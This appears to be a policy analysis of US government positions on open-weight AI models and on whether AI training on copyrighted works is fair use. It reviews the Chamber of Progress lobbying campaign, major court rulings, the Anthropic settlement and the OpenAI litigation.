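The July 2025 AI Action Plan gave supporters of open models much of what they wanted. It called on the government to create a supportive environment for open-source and open-weight models, and let developers decide whether to release their models. It recommended better access to computing power for startups and academics, further development of NAIRR, and efforts to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. IBM's chief executive praised the plan for prioritizing open innovation, according to Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*. The AI Alliance had wanted agencies to be told to prefer open models, but the plan did not include this.

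The plan therefore supported both of Chamber of Progress's 2024 requests, though a permanent NAIRR still depended on Congress. Soon afterward, in August 2025, the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed about $150 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science.

In August 2026 the White House prepared a voluntary process for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering American companies' open-weight models, so it is unclear whether Chinese ones would also be exempt. Because the review is voluntary, the exemption does not relieve developers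 of any legal duty. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposed a ban on open models but objected to the exemption, arguing that ordinary use of these models also poses foreseeable risks.

The administration has been less welcoming to Chinese open models. Officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The US trade representative's office regards this as a form of intellectual property theft. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios noted that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, warned that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

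According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of October the U.S. government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign companies it names. Beijing may limit access to Chinese models before Washington does. CNAS (2026), citing Reuters, says China's Commerce Ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the best models, possibly by barring their public release. If China does this, the argument that America must publish its models to keep up with Chinese ones will be somewhat weaker, but American researchers will need domestic open models more.

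## The request to treat AI training as fair use

Chamber of Progress reportedly asked the White House to treat AI training on copyrighted works as fair use, which would let developers train without permission or payment. The group may have wanted the administration to argue for fair use in court, declare it in an executive order or ask Congress to put it into law. Until then, it had generally wanted courts to decide the question.

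### The group's copyright campaign

In 2023 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, asked for comments on AI. Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) summarizes the group's reply, which opposed new laws on generative AI and copyright. The group also argued that "intermediate copying has always been fair use", referring to copies a developer makes while building a product and never shows to the public. This overstated the law, because courts decide fair use on the facts of each case.

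The group had launched Generate and Create, a public campaign for fair use, by June 2024, when Currier noted press coverage of it. Dayen (2025) writes in *'Progressive' Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* that the group's copyright lawyer worked on the campaign and led efforts to defend Midjourney, a corporate partner that artists had sued.

That October, more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against unlicensed training. In Chamber of Progress' *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024), Adam Eisgrau, who ran the group's copyright policy, warned against a "premature intervention" while courts were still considering the question. A month later the group opposed the TRAIN Act, a Senate bill to let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. In Chamber of Progress' *TRAIN Act Could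 Derail AI Innovation* (2024), Eisgrau objected to regulating "what may prove perfectly legal conduct". But the bill would not have decided whether training was legal, and an author who cannot find out what a developer copied will struggle to bring that question to court.

### The four factors

*Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech* (Pedigo, 2025), written on behalf of Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, sets out the four factors US courts weigh when deciding whether a use is fair. A court could apply them, for example, to a developer that buys a novel, scans it and uses the text to train a commercial chatbot.

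1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the developer. A transformative use, one with a new purpose or meaning, counts in its favor, and the developer wants the novel for its patterns of language, not to sell the story.
2. The nature of the work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, which helps the novelist.
3. The amount used. The developer copied the whole book, though courts also ask whether the purpose required that much.
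4. The effect on the market for the work. The novelist could lose sales if the chatbot reproduces the book, and could also lose license fees.

The fourth factor causes the most disagreement. Some rights holders add a third kind of harm, "market dilution", in which the chatbot floods the market with new novels that copy no one's text but compete with the original. The first factor does not settle a case alone. Law professor Edward Lee, who supports fair use for training, told senators that a model that routinely reproduces protected works because it has insufficient guardrails might fail the test even at the training stage (Lee, 2025).

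The president can't decide whether AI training is fair use. The Justice Department can tell a court the government's view without the court's permission, but the judge can disagree. An executive order declaring that training is fair use would not bind judges or the authors who sue. Congress could settle the matter by amending the Copyright Act.

### What other filings asked for

In its March 2025 filing, OpenAI presented copyright as part of the race with China and asked the government to preserve American models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material", according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*. Google favored "balanced copyright rules", including fair use and exceptions for text and data mining. Meta made the boldest known request of the three, asking for an executive order to clarify that training on public data is fair use, PYMNTS reported.

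AI Progress (2025), a separate coalition with a similar name, emphasized the "essential role" of existing copyright law. The Library Copyright Alliance, in *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also looked to the courts to find fair use, but asked that license terms restricting fair use be made unenforceable. Otherwise, a publisher could forbid a library to run computer analysis on a database, even where copyright law allows it.

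Authors Alliance (2025), a group of authors who favor wide access to their work, asked for immediate legislation recognizing training as fair use. It expected AI developers to win in court, but more than 35 lawsuits were already under way, and it thought waiting for the rulings could slow AI for years. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, wanted the government to be ready to legislate if the courts rejected fair use.

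The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and the News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, reportedly wanted AI companies to license the works they use. The wording of their March 2025 filings is unconfirmed, but both later backed the plaintiffs suing OpenAI.

### The arguments over purpose and licensing

The Department of Justice makes the fullest official case for fair use in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation. The department explains that a developer converts text into numbers from which a model learns linguistic patterns. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the department concluded that this purpose is highly transformative because it differs from reading, selling or republishing the text.

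Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in its own brief that training is not transformative and that a transformative purpose would not be decisive anyway. It relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which made it harder to defend a copy by claiming a new purpose when the copy serves much the same commercial use as the original. It also distinguished AI training from the 2015 Google Books case, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool. Unlike a search tool, which sends readers to books, a chatbot can write something they might read instead.

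The Justice Department argued that only the largest companies might be able to afford licensing fees, and that foreign competitors might not pay them. The Copyright Alliance replied that "robust" licensing markets for AI training already exist. Both could be right, since deals with big publishers are possible but a startup might still be unable to reach agreement with millions of individual authors.

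Counting missed license fees as harm also risks circular reasoning, since a missed fee is a legal harm only if the law required a license. But in 1994 the federal appeals court for New York counted lost licensing revenue against Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, because a working market for licenses existed. The OpenAI litigation is in New York, so the rights holders' licensing argument is probably stronger there than in California.

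### The court rulings

The first important ruling came a month before Chamber of Progress filed its comment. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of a case's points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On February 11, 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was infringement and not fair use, according to ABA Journal.

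In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on fair use in generative AI cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. But Anthropic had also downloaded and kept more than seven million pirated books, and Alsup left that part of the case for a trial on damages.

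In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown market harm. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" and thought AI could flood the market with substitutes for human work. Pedigo concludes from the two cases that the models "were likely developed unlawfully". That is misleading, since both developers won on the question of training itself. But Chhabria's reasoning suggested to later plaintiffs what evidence to bring.

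On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. It was the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported the decision as a general rule against fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That is probably too broad, because the court said it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross used Westlaw's summaries to build a competitor to Westlaw, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel has many uses that don't compete with the novel.

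Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the court for treating the headnotes as copyrightable. Its objection concerned merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

### Anthropic's settlement and the arithmetic of damages

A copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Because damages are awarded per work, an infringer who makes ten copies of one book normally owes a single award.

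Alsup let the authors bring a class action against Anthropic on behalf of other copyright owners whose books had been pirated. The final list covered 482,460 works. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump's Executive Order* (2026) put Anthropic's potential liability at about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in history. This came to about $3,100 per work, roughly four times the minimum but only 2% of the maximum. Mills dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

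The table multiplies the damages per work by three numbers of works.

| Works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,460 (works in the settlement) | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.4 billion |
| 7 million (approximate pirated copies) | $5.25 billion | $210 billion | $1.05 trillion |
| 10 million | $7.5 billion | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Some estimates of Anthropic's potential damages exceeded a trillion dollars, evidently based on multiplying seven million copies by the maximum award. But many of the copies were duplicates or books without the necessary registration, and the settlement list had about 500,000 entries.

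### The October 2025 filing

In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. Chamber of Progress's reply went well beyond the request attributed to its March comment. It asked President Trump for an executive order directing the Justice and Commerce Departments to oppose large plaintiff classes in AI copyright cases and to argue against "heavily compounded" statutory damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

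Dayen reported that the group also suggested arguing that such damages violate the constitutional right to due process. That argument would be hard to win, because the Supreme Court has long allowed statutory penalties unless they are wildly out of proportion to the offense. If the courts did not help, the group wanted the White House to draft a bill for Congress to limit damages in 2026.

Chamber of Progress estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion and called this "an existential risk". Its method is unconfirmed, but the figure equals exactly 10 million works at $150,000 each, so the group may have assumed that every work qualified for damages and that every infringement was willful. If works qualified at the same rate as in Anthropic's case, 10 million copies would yield a maximum of about $103 billion, which could still ruin many companies. The total could also be higher,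 since several developers may have copied the same books and each would owe separate damages.

The group also raised damages under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical protections such as those on YouTube. These damages range from $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention rather than per work. A company that bypassed the protections a million times could owe between $200 million and $2.5 billion, even if it copied the same few songs repeatedly.

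Chamber of Progress argued that class actions and statutory damages together create a "coercive dynamic", in which companies settle before the courts can clarify the law. Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025) quotes the group's complaint that Congress designed the system half a century ago for "discrete acts". Anthropic's case gives the argument some support, because the company had won on training but settled before an appeals court could review that ruling. But other cases, including those against OpenAI, have gone forward despite the threat of damages. And few authors could afford to sue over a claim worth $3,100, so without class actions most would probably recover nothing, even for plain piracy.

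The request was also unusual. Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue*, found that groups on both sides of the fair use debate wanted the courts to settle it, though at least one organization urged the administration to take a more active role. A year before making the request, Chamber of Progress had warned against premature intervention. It could argue that it still wanted judges to decide, but it was now asking the government to take a side.

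### The critics and the group's answer

Pedigo called the October request a "blank check" and argued that the group would not need the president if the law were on its side. That argument is weak, because parties with good cases often seek the government's support. Pedigo also wrote that the group wanted the White House to declare all AI training lawful, but Bloomberg Law described a narrower request, for the government to intervene in court to support fair use.

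The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Dayen, made a better objection. Doctorow thinks it is wrong to treat copying works for analysis as infringement, but "obviously right" that pirating e-books infringes copyright. He thinks the group was trying to conflate the two. The damages in Anthropic's case support this criticism, since they arose from pirated books and not from training on purchased ones.

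Other critics defended licensing. CreativeFuture, which represents the creative industries, warned in its October 2025 filing that copyright exceptions for AI would mean the "abrogation of private property". Complete Music Update expected rights holders to reply that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford licenses. This argument applies to the largest developers but not to small ones.

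Chamber of Progress did not respond to Dayen's request for comment. The closest thing to an answer is EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which the two groups filed that August in a lawsuit over Mosaic's language models. They argued that fair use should not depend on whether a developer lawfully acquired every copy in its training data. They pointed out that Alsup had expressed doubts about pirated sources but had not ruled that such sources always defeat fair use. Chhabria had written that calling a download piracy "begs the question" of whether it was fair.

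This only partly answers Doctorow. It may protect a developer that downloads a book solely to train a model, but Anthropic kept a library of pirated books. The brief also rejected the theory of market dilution, arguing that copyright is meant to prevent infringement, not creative competition. It compared AI to photography, which portrait painters once feared but later earned money from. One favorable precedent is weak evidence that AI will also give novelists a new source of income.

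### The administration's position and the OpenAI case

The July 2025 Action Plan did not address whether AI training is fair use, an omission Georgetown Law called a surprising snub to the AI industry. At the plan's launch, however, Trump said it was not "doable" for AI companies to pay for every work they use. Chamber of Progress cited these remarks heavily in its October filing.

The Copyright Office had been more cautious. Its May 2025 report suggested that some commercial training may not be fair use, depending on the context, according to Mintz's *US Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI Copyrightability* (2025). Lowenstein Sandler adds that the office considered fair use unlikely when a developer copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content, especially if licenses are available. The administration then tried to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter,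 who stayed in the post while the dispute went through the courts.

In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House said it believed that AI training does not violate copyright law, but it wanted the courts to decide. Pinsent Masons quotes its advice that Congress do nothing to affect the courts' decision on fair use. That advice ruled out the statute the Authors Alliance had requested, but not necessarily the limits on damages that Chamber of Progress wanted. The White House also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate licenses collectively, without saying when a license is required.

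On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed its statement supporting OpenAI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler described it as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. The filing met part of Chamber of Progress's request, but the department focused on training and, according to the firm, treated the acquisition of works as a separate issue. The firm's summary mentions no argument against class actions or statutory damages. There is no known executive order of the kind the group requested.

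OpenAI, Microsoft and the plaintiffs, who include the New York Times and the Authors Guild, have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on November 6, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Chamber of Progress filed one supporting OpenAI and Microsoft. Most of the briefs supported the plaintiffs, according to a count by Harfield (2026) for the Copyright Alliance.

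Market dilution is one of the main disputes. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, warned that a rule adopted for AI would spread to other fields. If Judge Stein accepts the market dilution theory, publishers could win without showing that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. If he rejects it, they will depend more on evidence of copied text and lost licensing revenue.
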